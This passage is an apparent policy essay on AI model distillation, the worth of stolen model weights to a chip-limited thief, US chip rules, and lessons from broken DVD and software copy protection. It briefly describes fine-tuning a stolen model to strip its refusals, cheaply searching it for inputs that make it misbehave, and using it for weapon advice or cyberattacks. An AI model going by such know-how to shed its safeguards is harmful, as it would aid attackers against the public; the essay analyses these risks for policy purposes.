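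In April 2026, Epoch AI used such results to estimate how much compute distillation saves. On GPQA, the R1 students appeared to need several times less pretraining compute than models trained without a teacher, and on MATH at least a hundred times less. The large gap between the two tests suggests that either figure could mislead, so Epoch AI looked at broader evidence. Olmo 3, whose developers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. In head-to-head votes, people preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5-mini only about 56 percent of the time, although GPT-5-mini does much worse on some benchmarks. Epoch AI tentatively concluded that distillation can reduce compute several-fold across a broad range of abilities.

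Epoch AI cautions that students lose ability as they get smaller, and it would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same broad set of skills. It adds that developers may tune a student to particular benchmarks, so that it does worse than expected elsewhere, and that a model probably can't learn to reason in many different settings without a lot of its own reinforcement learning.

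A saving in compute can be turned into time. If ability depends on effective compute (training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the methods), then

months gained = 12 × log(saving) ÷ log(yearly growth in the leader's effective compute)

If we assume the leader's effective compute grows tenfold a year, a threefold saving in compute is worth 5.7 months and a fivefold saving 8.4 months. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so without a threefold saving they might have trailed by about a year. The saving puts the follower closer behind the leader, but the gain doesn't build up from year to year. The follower then depends on the leader's next model to distill from.

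### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026. Six days later Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that the government had information that "Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable for the development of its K3 model", according to SiliconANGLE's *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI* (2026). CyberScoop noted that he didn't explain how the government knew. OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had been distilled from OpenAI's models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

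Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, because there wasn't time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) points out that Fable went on sale only 37 days before Moonshot announced K3. Customers could use it for only about 18 of those days, because Anthropic withdrew it on June 12, after the government's order, and restored access on July 1. Moonshot must have finished most or all of K3's pretraining before Fable went on sale. Fine-tuning on a teacher's answers also comes early in post-training, and Lambert describes a long series of further steps between that and a finished model.

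The September advisory nevertheless repeats the charge, listing Fable 5 among 18 American models that it says Moonshot distilled for Kimi K2 and K3. Both accounts could be right, since Moonshot may have put many questions to Fable in those 18 days without gaining much from the answers before the launch. A good deal of evidence also suggests that K3 learned from older models. Anthropic had traced 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot by February, and the advisory says that Moonshot had been extracting data from Claude and GPT models since the middle of 2025. So K3 probably learned something from American models, but little of it from Fable.

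China's Ministry of Commerce also used the dates in its defense. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), published on July 27, it said the accusations lacked evidence and ignored the "extremely short interval" between the release of American frontier models and Chinese ones. This is a good argument against Fable as the teacher, but not against models that had been on sale for months.

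The ministry also accused the United States of a double standard, saying that American companies distill Chinese models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that one of them, Thinking Machines, used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to begin fine-tuning its model Inkling. This was legal because Moonshot had published K2.5's weights, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competitors.

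### Why reinforcement learning may make teachers less important

Lambert argues more broadly that distillation contributes less to a finished model than it used to. When developers did little reinforcement learning, much of a model's improvement after pretraining came from fine-tuning on a teacher's answers. Now more of it comes from reinforcement learning, in which the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's answers can't replace them.

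In *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, also argues that a teacher's answers mostly give the student a start and that the big gains in ability come afterwards. The start matters because a model that never succeeds at a task has nothing to learn from. A model that succeeds once in 100 attempts needs 100 attempts on average for each success, but only five if a few thousand examples from a teacher raise its success rate to one in five. A teacher therefore saves the most compute on tasks that the student almost always fails. Lambert's example is CritPt, a physics benchmark on which American developers are far ahead.

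A developer without a teacher model can instead have its own model attempt each problem many times, then train it on the correct solutions. Beren points out that DeepSeek trained a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without any examples of reasoning. This was less efficient and the model behaved oddly at times, but it learned to reason. Beren also observes that American developers pay human experts to write out solutions, and that Chinese developers could do the same with experts in China. The Chinese developers prefer to question a model because it is cheaper.

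But a teacher can also help with reinforcement learning. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, which is one way to decide what to reward. Anthropic says distillers also use Claude to write the tens of thousands of different tasks a student needs for practice. Beren considers good, varied practice environments one of the bottlenecks, so a teacher that could build them would be more valuable than he acknowledges. Lambert doubts that such help has mattered much so far, because the known samples were small, grading by models is unreliable, and a model like Fable is too expensive to use at every step.

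Chinese companies might still have suitable teacher models if they lost access to the best closed ones. Lambert reports that the strongest model is often not the best teacher, and that developers of open models have had trouble improving their students by switching to stronger teachers. Open models are also easier to learn from, because developers can modify them. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that a complete cutoff would be a temporary setback, and would hurt independent companies more than large ones such as ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

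Most parties to this debate have a stake in it. Anthropic sells the answers that distillers collect, Beren says that Zyphra also distills models, and Lambert has helped build an open model with distilled data. Lambert's argument from the mechanics of training is still strong, since nobody disputes that a student model must practice. It implies that distillation can't replace a developer's own training, but distillation could still save a lot.

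### How far open models trail closed ones

Open models take months to match closed ones. If distillation worked as well as theft, they would do so almost as soon as the closed models went on sale. But the delay has shrunk. Cloutier and colleagues measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began each era of language models. On their tests, a revised version of R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the present era of agents, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and Z.AI's GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after six. Cloutier and colleagues say the delay has halved with each era, but there have been only three eras, and GLM-5.2's six months is more than two-thirds of R1's 8.5.

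The size of the lag depends heavily on the test. When K3 came out, scaling01 compared it with earlier American models on two well-known indexes:

| Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|
| K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| K3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (preliminary) | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Forecast for Moonshot or Z.AI to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 | 6.6 to 12.5 months |

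The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agentic and short programming tasks, at which K3 is strong. The Epoch index accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3 the open weights escalation*, Lambert estimated three to five months, down from the six to nine that people debated before K3.

Even the longer estimates may be too short, because developers know what the public benchmarks contain and can build practice tasks that closely resemble them. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because of the software around it, even though K3 scores higher on their own tests. Moonshot acknowledged "a noticeable gap in user experience" between K3 and the best closed models, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*.

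Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported 35 benchmarks for K3, but scaling01 found that none covered very long documents or dangerous abilities in biology or hacking, and that they included little serious mathematics. When Epoch AI independently tested K3 on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3 also has to write more text than its American rivals to reach an answer, which few benchmarks measure.

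Release dates also hide part of the lag. Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, it released Fable 114 days later. If Chinese companies release their models sooner after training, the real lag is up to almost four months longer than release dates suggest. But long delays can't explain why the measured lag has shrunk, because they aren't new. OpenAI waited 218 days after training to release GPT-4.

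Current evidence suggests that developers who use distillation and other catch-up methods are still roughly four to six months behind the leading models on broad tests, and further behind on abilities that benchmarks measure poorly. A thief who stole the weights on the day of release would have no lag, and one who stole them when training ended would have the model before customers did.

### Defenses and what they cost honest customers

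Anthropic looks for distillers by their patterns: huge numbers of similar prompts, all aimed at one skill, from accounts that act in step. Any such detector makes mistakes, and distillers are rare enough for small error rates to matter. Imagine a service with 10 million honest accounts and 24,000 fraudulent ones, and a detector that catches 90 percent of the fraudulent accounts:

| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Distillers caught | Honest customers flagged | Honest share of all flagged accounts |
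|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21,600 | 100,000 | 82% |
| 0.1% | 21,600 | 10,000 | 32% |
| 0.01% | 21,600 | 1,000 | 4% |

Anthropic has also tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, because distillers abused those programs most. Honest students and researchers now face the stricter checks too. Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-owned companies applies even to subsidiaries outside China that have never distilled a model.

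Hiding a model's reasoning protects what distillers want most. Lambert believes this is why Google quickly stopped showing its Gemini models' reasoning, which some early academic research had relied on. Hiding the reasoning also takes away one way for customers to check how the model reached its answer. The protection is incomplete, because distillers can ask the model to reconstruct its thinking, and software can have flaws. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process, which condenses long conversations. The flaw let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could have made distillation cheaper.

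The September advisory suggests a more aggressive measure, in which developers would subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that every false alarm would leave an ordinary customer with worse answers and no way of knowing. Distillers may even suffer less than honest customers, because they can run the code they receive, compare answers from several accounts and throw away the bad ones. Someone who asks about a contract or a medicine may just believe the reply.

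The surest defense is not to sell the best model. But the developer then gives up the revenue, honest customers go without the model, and fewer people have the strongest AI. Lambert wrote in February that no leading developer would soon stop selling API access to its models. A developer can instead use its best model internally for some months before selling it. This delays distillers, but they can still begin within a day of the model going on sale, as MiniMax did.

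### An experiment that would measure the effect

DeepSeek made part of the necessary comparison in its paper on R1. It trained a Qwen model with 32 billion weights by reinforcement learning alone, and the model scored 47 percent on AIME and 55 percent on GPQA. A Qwen model of the same size distilled from R1 scored 72.6 and 62.1 percent. Distillation clearly worked better at that size and took less compute. But the distilled model had no reinforcement learning afterward, so the comparison doesn't show how much of its advantage would remain after the extensive reinforcement learning that developers now give their models.

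A better experiment would start with several copies of one pretrained model. One copy would get no teacher, one would learn from a good open model, and one from the best closed model, with its reasoning hidden as it is for customers. All of them would then go through the same reinforcement learning, and the researchers would test them at regular intervals on problems that nobody had published. The result would be a ratio:

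saving = compute needed without a teacher ÷ compute needed with one, for the same score

If the copy without a teacher caught up after a little more training, Lambert and Beren would be right that a cutoff would barely slow Chinese developers. If it needed three or five times the compute, Epoch AI's estimate would hold for modern training too. And if the copy trained on the open teacher did as well as the one trained on the closed teacher, guarding the closed model's answers would achieve little, however much distillation helped. The researchers would have to repeat the test at several model sizes, because a large model may need a teacher less than a small one does.

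The hard part is finding a model that was never trained on another model's output. The internet is now full of text that AI models wrote, including their reasoning, and anyone who trains on it distills a little by accident. Beren doubts that Microsoft removed all of it from the training data of a recent model that was supposed to learn reasoning from scratch. Researchers could avoid this by training only on text from before late 2022, but the model would know nothing more recent.

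Market trends are a poor substitute for a controlled experiment. According to scaling01, Chinese models have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since some time between August and October 2025, which could be a sign of larger-scale distillation. It could equally mean that following is easier than leading, that Chinese developers concentrated on what the index measures, or that two of them were lucky. A leading American developer could run the controlled experiment most easily, because it has the chips and is allowed to use its own model as the teacher. But if it published the result, its rivals would learn how much they gain by distilling its models.

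## What a stolen copy is worth to a thief with fewer chips

Dario Amodei wrote on Anthropic's website in July 2026 that open models cost nothing besides the compute needed to run them. The same is true of a stolen model once the thief has the file. A thief who takes the weights on the day of release gets the developer's model itself, without the four-to-six-month delay that distillers face. But thieves usually have fewer chips than the company they rob, which limits some uses of the model much more than others.

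### The chips that one copy needs

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the fast memory of one chip or of several chips wired closely together. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.4 terabytes in theory, so a thief would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes each just to hold them. The real file is somewhat larger and needs 20. K3 uses only about 104 billion of its weights for any one token, according to the cloud company Lambda, but this reduces only the arithmetic. All the weights still have to be in memory because the next token may need different ones.

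Running the model takes more chips than holding it. They also need room for the text the model is working on, and the software has to divide the model evenly among them. The documentation for SGLang, a free program for running large models, lists these minimums for one copy of Moonshot AI's K3:

| Chip | Number needed |
|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 32 |
| Nvidia H200 | 16 |
| Nvidia B200 | 16 |
| Nvidia B300 | 8 |
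| Huawei Ascend A3 | 32 |

This is cheap by industry standards. Hyperstack, which rents out chips, ran K3 on 32 H100s at a spot price of $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day. A thief willing to accept a slower and somewhat worse model needs even fewer chips, since the compressed version that an outsider made the day after release would fit in the memory of 12.

One copy can't serve many people, however. In SGLang's tests, a server with eight B300s handled between 60 and 101 requests at once, depending on the settings. Moonshot itself stopped accepting new subscribers in July 2026, a few days after launching Kimi K3, because demand had come close to the limit of its chips, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026). Moonshot had the weights, the staff who made them and the right to use them, but too few chips to sell the model to everyone who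 wanted it.

### A million chips against 50,000

Suppose that a developer has a million B300s and a thief has 50,000, and that both run a model like K3 on all of them:

| | Chips | Servers, each with one copy | Agents working at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 7.5 to 12.6 million |
| Thief | 50,000 | 6,250 | 375,000 to 630,000 |

The thief and the owner have the same model, but the owner can run twenty times as many agents. The numbers are rough, because SGLang measured fairly short requests, and agents reading long documents would use more memory. A closed frontier model may also be larger than K3. Neither difference changes the twenty-to-one ratio, as long as both sides run the model equally well.

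Only a state or a large company could afford the chips that the thief in this example uses. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives a late-November rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300. At that price, 50,000 would cost about $3 billion a year.

The owner's advantage may be smaller than twenty to one in practice, because a developer has customers to serve and a successor to train. If that work took 90 percent of its chips, it would have 100,000 left for its own projects, only twice the thief's whole fleet. An intelligence service with no customers could use all its chips. A thief that already sells AI could replace its own model with the stolen one and offer a better service, but it couldn't serve many more people because its chips are already busy.

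### Which uses need a large fleet

Some uses of a model depend on having more copies than a competitor, while others only require enough copies for the job. The table below applies SGLang's figures to five uses. Apart from the 10,000 agents that OpenAI used on the Navier–Stokes problem, the numbers of agents are illustrative:

| Use | Agents | B300 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Advice on building a weapon | 1 | 8 |
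| Searching the model for inputs that make it misbehave | 100 | 8 to 16 |
| One large cyberattack | 1,000 | 80 to 136 |
| A research effort on the scale of OpenAI's | 10,000 | 800 to 1,340 |
| Replacing 1 percent of American workers, one agent each | 1.7 million | 135,000 to 227,000 |

The thief has far more chips than it needs for the first four rows and far too few for the last. The thief's shortage of chips therefore protects the owner's economic position much better than it protects the public from an attack.

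The fourth row is the most surprising. Renting that many B300s for the 88 hours OpenAI's agents took would cost about $500,000 to $850,000 at the late-November price. OpenAI's figure was in the millions, so this estimate may be low, perhaps because OpenAI's unreleased model is bigger than K3. Even if the true requirement were ten times higher, the thief could run several such efforts at once. The owner could run twenty times as many. That difference matters in a race to improve AI itself, where the thief would also need chips for experiments.

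Cyberattacks fall in between. A thief needs few copies for one attack, but the owner can use more copies, and a newer model, to find and fix flaws in the software the thief hopes to break into. The thief's best chance is soon after the theft. A long campaign against many well-defended targets would depend more on how many copies the thief can run.

### Who has the chips

Researchers compare fleets of different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* defines a chip's value in this unit as its peak number of 8-bit operations per second divided by an H100's. This ratio gives little information about the chip's memory, which often limits how fast a model runs.

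By this measure, the world's chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the total, Epoch AI estimates. OpenAI and Anthropic own few chips and mostly rent from such companies, so some chips appear twice in this table:

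| Holder, end of 2025 | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Google (owned, including chips it rents out) | About 5 million |
| Meta (owned) | 2.3 million |
| All of China | About 2 million |
| OpenAI (used) | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic (used) | Probably over 1 million |
| xAI (used) | 600,000 to 700,000 |

The figure for China is based on Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), which estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's compute. The amount smuggled could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million, which would put China's total between about 1.5 and 2.8 million. At the middle estimate, all of China's companies and agencies together had only slightly more compute than OpenAI.

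The United States has received about seven times as much AI compute as China since 2022, a smaller gap than the tenfold one Epoch AI reports between Anthropic and its Chinese rivals. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the American share at 72 percent and the Chinese share at about 10 percent, including the chips China makes itself.

Two real data centers resemble those of the invented owner and thief. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a site in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents that cost $6.4 billion to build. The world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has about fourteen times Horinger's capacity. Horinger runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, and SGLang already supports K3 on them, although with some features missing. A Chinese thief would therefore not depend entirely on Nvidia.

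The gap will probably not close soon. OpenAI's compute quadrupled each year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's total roughly tripled in 2025. If a thief's fleet tripled while the owner's quadrupled, an advantage of 20 to 1 would grow to about 27 to 1 after a year. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. In April, Epoch AI thought China was unlikely to narrow the gap much within two or three years, though Epoch was less certain about the longer run.

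### The American rule on renting chips abroad

None of these figures for China include the chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Renting them let the companies use Nvidia's best processors without importing any, and it was generally legal until November 19, 2026, when a US rule restricting it took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing chip controls through data centers in third countries.

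Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a rule that restricts sending advanced American chips to data centers anywhere in the world. A supplier needs a license if it knows that the data center will provide "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China or certain other countries. Data centers already providing such compute have 90 days to obtain a license. The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned companies, because officials fear that dealers there will pass the chips on.

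"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation. An H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the limit is about 760 H100s, enough to run 23 copies of K3. The limit applies to each data center, or to a group of centers that work as one. The rule could keep a Chinese company from renting enough chips to run a large number of agents or train a large model, but a customer who wanted to run only a few copies could stay under the limit.

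The rule would probably do little to stop a state from using stolen weights, because an intelligence service would not want to load them onto a foreign company's machines, where someone might recognize them. It matters more to the companies that such a state might share the weights with. American regulations now place tighter controls on the chips a thief needs, but the rule also formally abolishes the export category that the Biden administration had created for model weights.

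People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more if it lost its overseas compute entirely. They said this a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot may keep some of its access. Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, was already late by then, partly because American developers had become better at blocking distillation. One source said the rule could delay it into 2027. Z.AI has meanwhile released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion weights. The company says GLM-5.4 performs as well as models three or four times that size.

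If Moonshot released a major model only once a year, its latest would be six months old on average instead of three, which would make a stolen model more attractive. Chip controls reduce what a thief can do with a copy, but they also give the companies they affect more reason to want one.

### How fast a copy ages

By Epoch AI's measurements, the best score on its Capabilities Index had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024. A stolen model's score doesn't change, so

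points behind = 14 × months since the theft ÷ 12

After six months, the stolen copy is 7 points behind. For comparison, when Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, it beat the previous best, GPT-6 Astra, by 5 points.

A thief should also compare the copy with what it could have had without stealing anything. K3 trailed the leading models by about five months on Epoch AI's index. If open models stay that far behind and improve at the same rate, a model stolen on its release day compares like this:

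| Months after the theft | Against the owner's best model | Against the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Level | 6 points ahead |
| 3 | 3.5 points behind | 2 points ahead |
| 5 | 6 points behind | Level |
| 12 | 14 points behind | 8 points behind |

On these assumptions, the theft puts the thief about five months ahead of open models, after which the thief could download an equally good model. The sooner after training the thief copies the weights, the longer this lead is. If Anthropic kept Mythos for 114 days before releasing Fable, as Cloutier and colleagues calculate, a thief who took Mythos on the first day would have been almost nine months ahead.

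The index can mislead because it averages many benchmarks and progress comes in jumps. Open models also lag further behind on abilities that benchmarks measure poorly, so a stolen model might stay useful for longer than the table suggests.

A stolen copy stays useful longer for some purposes than for others. Instructions for a biological weapon work as well after two years as on the day of the theft, because human bodies can't be patched like software. The copy becomes less useful for hacking as defenders fix the flaws it can find, though this happens slowly where operators keep running old software. It is most useful for finding weaknesses in the owner's agents while the owner still runs the same model, but it may later reveal faults that the owner's newer models share.

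### What the thief can do to the copy

The thief can also modify the file, and the cheapest way is to fine-tune it, for example to remove its refusals. Training K3 on a billion tokens would take about 6 × 104 billion × 1 billion, or 6.2 × 10²⁰ operations. At the chip prices and efficiency that Denain and Wu assume, this would cost between $750 and $3,500. Memory is the bigger obstacle. Training every weight usually takes about 16 bytes of memory per weight, so K3 would need about 560 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Engineers can avoid most of this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small set of additional ones. A criminal group could therefore fine-tune K3, and the expense would be negligible for a thief with 50,000 chips.

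Making a stolen model run faster helps a thief who is short of chips. By the time Moonshot published its K3 model, outsiders had already trained a small helper model that predicts the next few tokens, which K3 then checks all at once. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), an announcement from the vLLM project, which develops software for running models, this raised the speed for a single user from 118 to 370 tokens a second on 16 chips. The speedup is smaller when a server is already busy with many requests.

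The thief would have to do such work alone, because someone with a secret copy can't ask for help in public. K3's developers shared some of their code, an independent programmer improved it, and the vLLM team tested and adopted the improvements within a day. If the model has an unusual design, as K3 does, the thief must also write software to run it, unless that was stolen too. Until the software is good, the owner's advantage may be more than twenty to one.

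Distilling the copy into a smaller model would also let the thief do more with the same chips. If the smaller model needed a fifth of the compute per token, 50,000 chips could do the work of 250,000, and the owner's advantage would fall from 20:1 to 4:1. However, the smaller model would lose some ability, and the owner can make small models too, so distillation helps the thief only on tasks for which the owner still needs the large model.

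The most ambitious thief would keep training the stolen model so that it fell behind more slowly. If the thief's researchers improved the copy at a quarter of the owner's pace, it would be about 5 points behind after six months instead of 7, and the gap would still grow every month. A company with good researchers might do better to train its own next model on the stolen model's outputs, since it understands its own model and can keep improving it after the copy is obsolete.

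### What would change the result

More efficient inference would let the thief run more agents, but not necessarily more relative to the owner. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew only 2.6 times. Epoch AI's index compares hardware, including memory and the links between chips, so most of this gain goes to whoever can buy the newest chips. A thief limited to old chips by export controls gets only the improvements in software. Even those could bring more uses within its reach, because a use that needs a fixed number of agents takes fewer chips each year.

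Memory may become less of a constraint for China. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable high-bandwidth memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. Running a model often depends more on memory than training does, so Huawei's chips might become more competitive for running a stolen model than for training a new one.

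A state that pooled its chips would change the comparison most. At the end of 2025, China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI's 1.7 million and perhaps twice as many as Anthropic had. On those figures, if the Chinese government had stolen Anthropic's weights and taken over every AI chip in the country, it could have run more copies than Anthropic. It wouldn't matter much that the chips were scattered across the country, because each copy of a finished model needs only a server or a few, whereas training a frontier model requires tens of thousands of chips working together.

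China has some practice in planning computing on a national scale. *More than Meets the AI* (Hanso 2025) describes a state program to increase computing capacity and reports that the country had 14 national supercomputing centers and 633 large data centers in 2023. Taking over the chips would still badly disrupt Chinese companies, which need them to serve customers and train their own models. The United States could also do the same in response, which would bring the ratio back to about seven to one against China.

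Finally, the owner might stop improving its models. A stolen copy falls behind only because newer models are better, so if progress halted, it would stay as good as the best model indefinitely. A sudden end to the supply of new chips, for example after a war over Taiwan, would slow progress without stopping it, because developers could still find better methods for the chips they have. An agreement to pause would have a stronger effect. If the United States and China slowed AI development by treaty, as the AI Futures Project proposes, a thief who took the best model at the start could use it for years instead of months before it was outdated. Negotiators would therefore need to secure the existing weights before agreeing to stop making better ones.

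## Whether the failure of software copy protection is a precedent

Film studios and software companies have spent decades selling files that cost almost nothing to copy, and hackers broke most of the technical protection on them. This seems a bad sign for anyone who hopes to keep model weights exclusive, though the comparison is imperfect. The studios earned far more from DVDs after hackers broke the protection than before, and, unlike the owners of model weights, they never had to worry about a thief who wanted only one copy.

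### Why the lock fails

Encryption normally protects a message from outsiders, who don't have the key, but copy protection has to protect a film from the person who bought it. To watch the film, the buyer needs both the encrypted copy and a player that contains the key. The seller can hide the key inside the player, but the buyer can take the player apart or examine its memory while it runs. Even if the key stays hidden, the buyer can record the picture and sound as the film plays.

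Copy protection fails once a single buyer breaks it, because everyone else can copy the unlocked version. Suppose each buyer has a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaking it, independently of the others. With a million buyers, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99.99 percent. With 1,000 people, roughly the number who might have access to a file inside a company, it is about 1 percent. Employees may be more skilled than buyers, and spies may offer them bribes, so each one's chance of success is probably higher. Even so, selling a file to the public exposes it far more than keeping it on a company's own servers.

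### The Darknet paper

Four Microsoft engineers set out this problem in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways people share copied files, from swapping floppy disks to online services such as Napster. They made three assumptions:

- Some users will obtain any widely distributed file in a form they can copy.
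- Users will copy a file if they can and if it interests them.
- Fast connections link the users.

So copy protection can delay a file's arrival on the darknet but can't prevent it. The engineers called a system weak if a method that breaks one player also works on all the others, and noted that most commercial systems had this weakness.

The engineers also asked whether anyone could shut the darknet down. Lawsuits had worked best against centralized services. Napster left the songs on its users' computers but kept a central index of them, and courts effectively closed it. Its successor, Gnutella, had no central index, but a tiny fraction of its users supplied most of the files, and copyright owners could identify and sue them. The engineers expected that if lawsuits closed every public network, people would still share files with friends, who would pass them on to other friends. They concluded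 that even weak protection works well when the groups of sharers are isolated, and that strong protection achieves little when the groups are well connected.

They advised sellers to treat piracy as a competitor and to compete on convenience and price rather than strengthen the locks. A locked song is less useful than a pirated one because the buyer can't play it everywhere, so stronger locks may drive customers away.

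Biddle and colleagues limited this argument to files that companies sell to thousands or millions of nearly anonymous people. They explicitly excluded military and industrial secrets, and the weights of a closed model are an industrial secret. Their paper is therefore a good guide to what happens once weights reach the public, but it gives little reason to think that closed weights will get out.

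### DVDs, high-definition discs and video cables

Film studios began selling DVDs in the United States in early 1997, encrypted with a system called CSS. In late September 1999, Jon Johansen, a 15-year-old Norwegian, and two people he knew only online reverse-engineered a licensed player's software and found the encryption method and keys. They wrote DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, and within months hundreds of websites were offering it. In *Universal City Studios, Inc. v. Reimerdes* (2000), a judge in the Southern District of New York barred a hacker magazine from posting the program or linking to it. The judge compared a pirate's printing press to a poisoned well, which the authorities can close, but considered DeCSS more like a disease that passes from person to person, because finding the first case no longer stops it once it has spread.

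The industry designed AACS, the system for high-definition discs, to recover from such a break by using new keys on later discs. In February 2007 someone using the name Arnezami extracted a key from a player program and said it unlocked every existing disc, according to Princeton CITP, the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. *AACS Plays Whack-a-Mole with Extracted Key* (Felten, 2007) describes how, by May, the people who controlled AACS were trying to make websites remove the key, which is just a 128-bit number. *Digg Users Revolt Over AACS Key* (Princeton CITP) describes how users of the news site Digg reposted it until the site gave in. Freedom to Tinker, a blog about technology policy, reported that the industry was issuing new keys every ninety days, but that after four generations of discs the popular tools could still unlock them all.

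In September 2010 someone published the master key of HDCP, which encrypts video on the cable between a player and a television. Every HDCP device has a public key, which it shows to other devices, and a private key that the licensing authority calculates from the master key. If M is the master key (a symmetric table of numbers) and a and b are two devices' public keys, their private keys are Ma and Mb. Each device combines its own private key with the other's public key, and both get the same shared secret:

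b · (Ma) = a · (Mb)

Anyone who knows M, the HDCP master key, can calculate the secret shared by any pair of devices, or make valid keys for an unlicensed device. Princeton CITP's *Understanding the HDCP Master Key Leak* explains that researchers had predicted this in 2001, when they showed that an attacker with the keys of a modest number of devices could work out M, since each private key reveals a little about it. People who distill an AI model also combine many small pieces of information about it, but they never recover the original weights.

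### What happened to DVD sales

The judge in the DVD case warned that DeCSS could "injure or destroy" the studios' ability to sell films on DVD. The figures that DEG (2010), the home entertainment industry's trade group, published a decade later show what Americans actually spent on buying and renting them:

| Year | DVDs | All home video, including tapes and digital |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | $1.1 billion | $13.9 billion |
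| 2001 | $5.3 billion | $16.9 billion |
| 2003 | $13.1 billion | $20.7 billion |
| 2006 | $20.2 billion | $21.6 billion |
| 2009 | $16.4 billion | $20.0 billion |

Spending on DVDs rose eighteenfold in the seven years after CSS was broken. More than half of the increase replaced spending on videotapes, but combined spending on discs and tapes still grew by 55 percent. This doesn't show that piracy was harmless, because nobody knows how much the studios would have earned if CSS had remained secure. Piracy was also inconvenient at first. A film compressed to 650 megabytes took about 26 hours to download over a 56-kilobit modem, while renting the disc cost a few dollars.

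Broken copy protection also kept some of its value because it still gave the industry leverage over manufacturers. Companies needed a CSS license to sell DVD players, and the license barred them from making equipment with a digital output that people could use for copying. Princeton CITP expected mainstream manufacturers to keep licensing HDCP even after the leak. TechSpot reported that Intel, which developed HDCP, said several hundred licensees would continue to use it and that the law offered remedies against anyone who sold a device to defeat it. An AI developer could expect similar restraint from established companies if its weights leaked, but not from a foreign intelligence service.

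### When piracy helps the seller

Some programs become more useful as more people use them, because users can exchange files and teach one another. Economists call this a network externality. In *Software Piracy*, Conner and Rumelt (1991) modeled pirates as additional users who make the program more valuable to paying customers. They found that leaving a program unprotected can raise profits and lower prices. According to AcaWiki's *A Network Effects Perspective on Software Piracy*, this can happen when the externality is strong and protection mostly makes pirates give up the program instead of buying it.

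A simplified example shows how this works. Suppose that a program has 1,000 buyers and 1,000 pirates, and that each buyer will pay $50 plus 5 cents for every user. With 2,000 users, the seller can charge $150 and earns $150,000. Effective protection would turn some of the pirates into buyers and drive the rest away:

| Share of pirates who become buyers | Users | Price | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
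| 10% | 1,100 | $105 | $115,500 |
| 30% | 1,300 | $115 | $149,500 |
| 50% | 1,500 | $125 | $187,500 |

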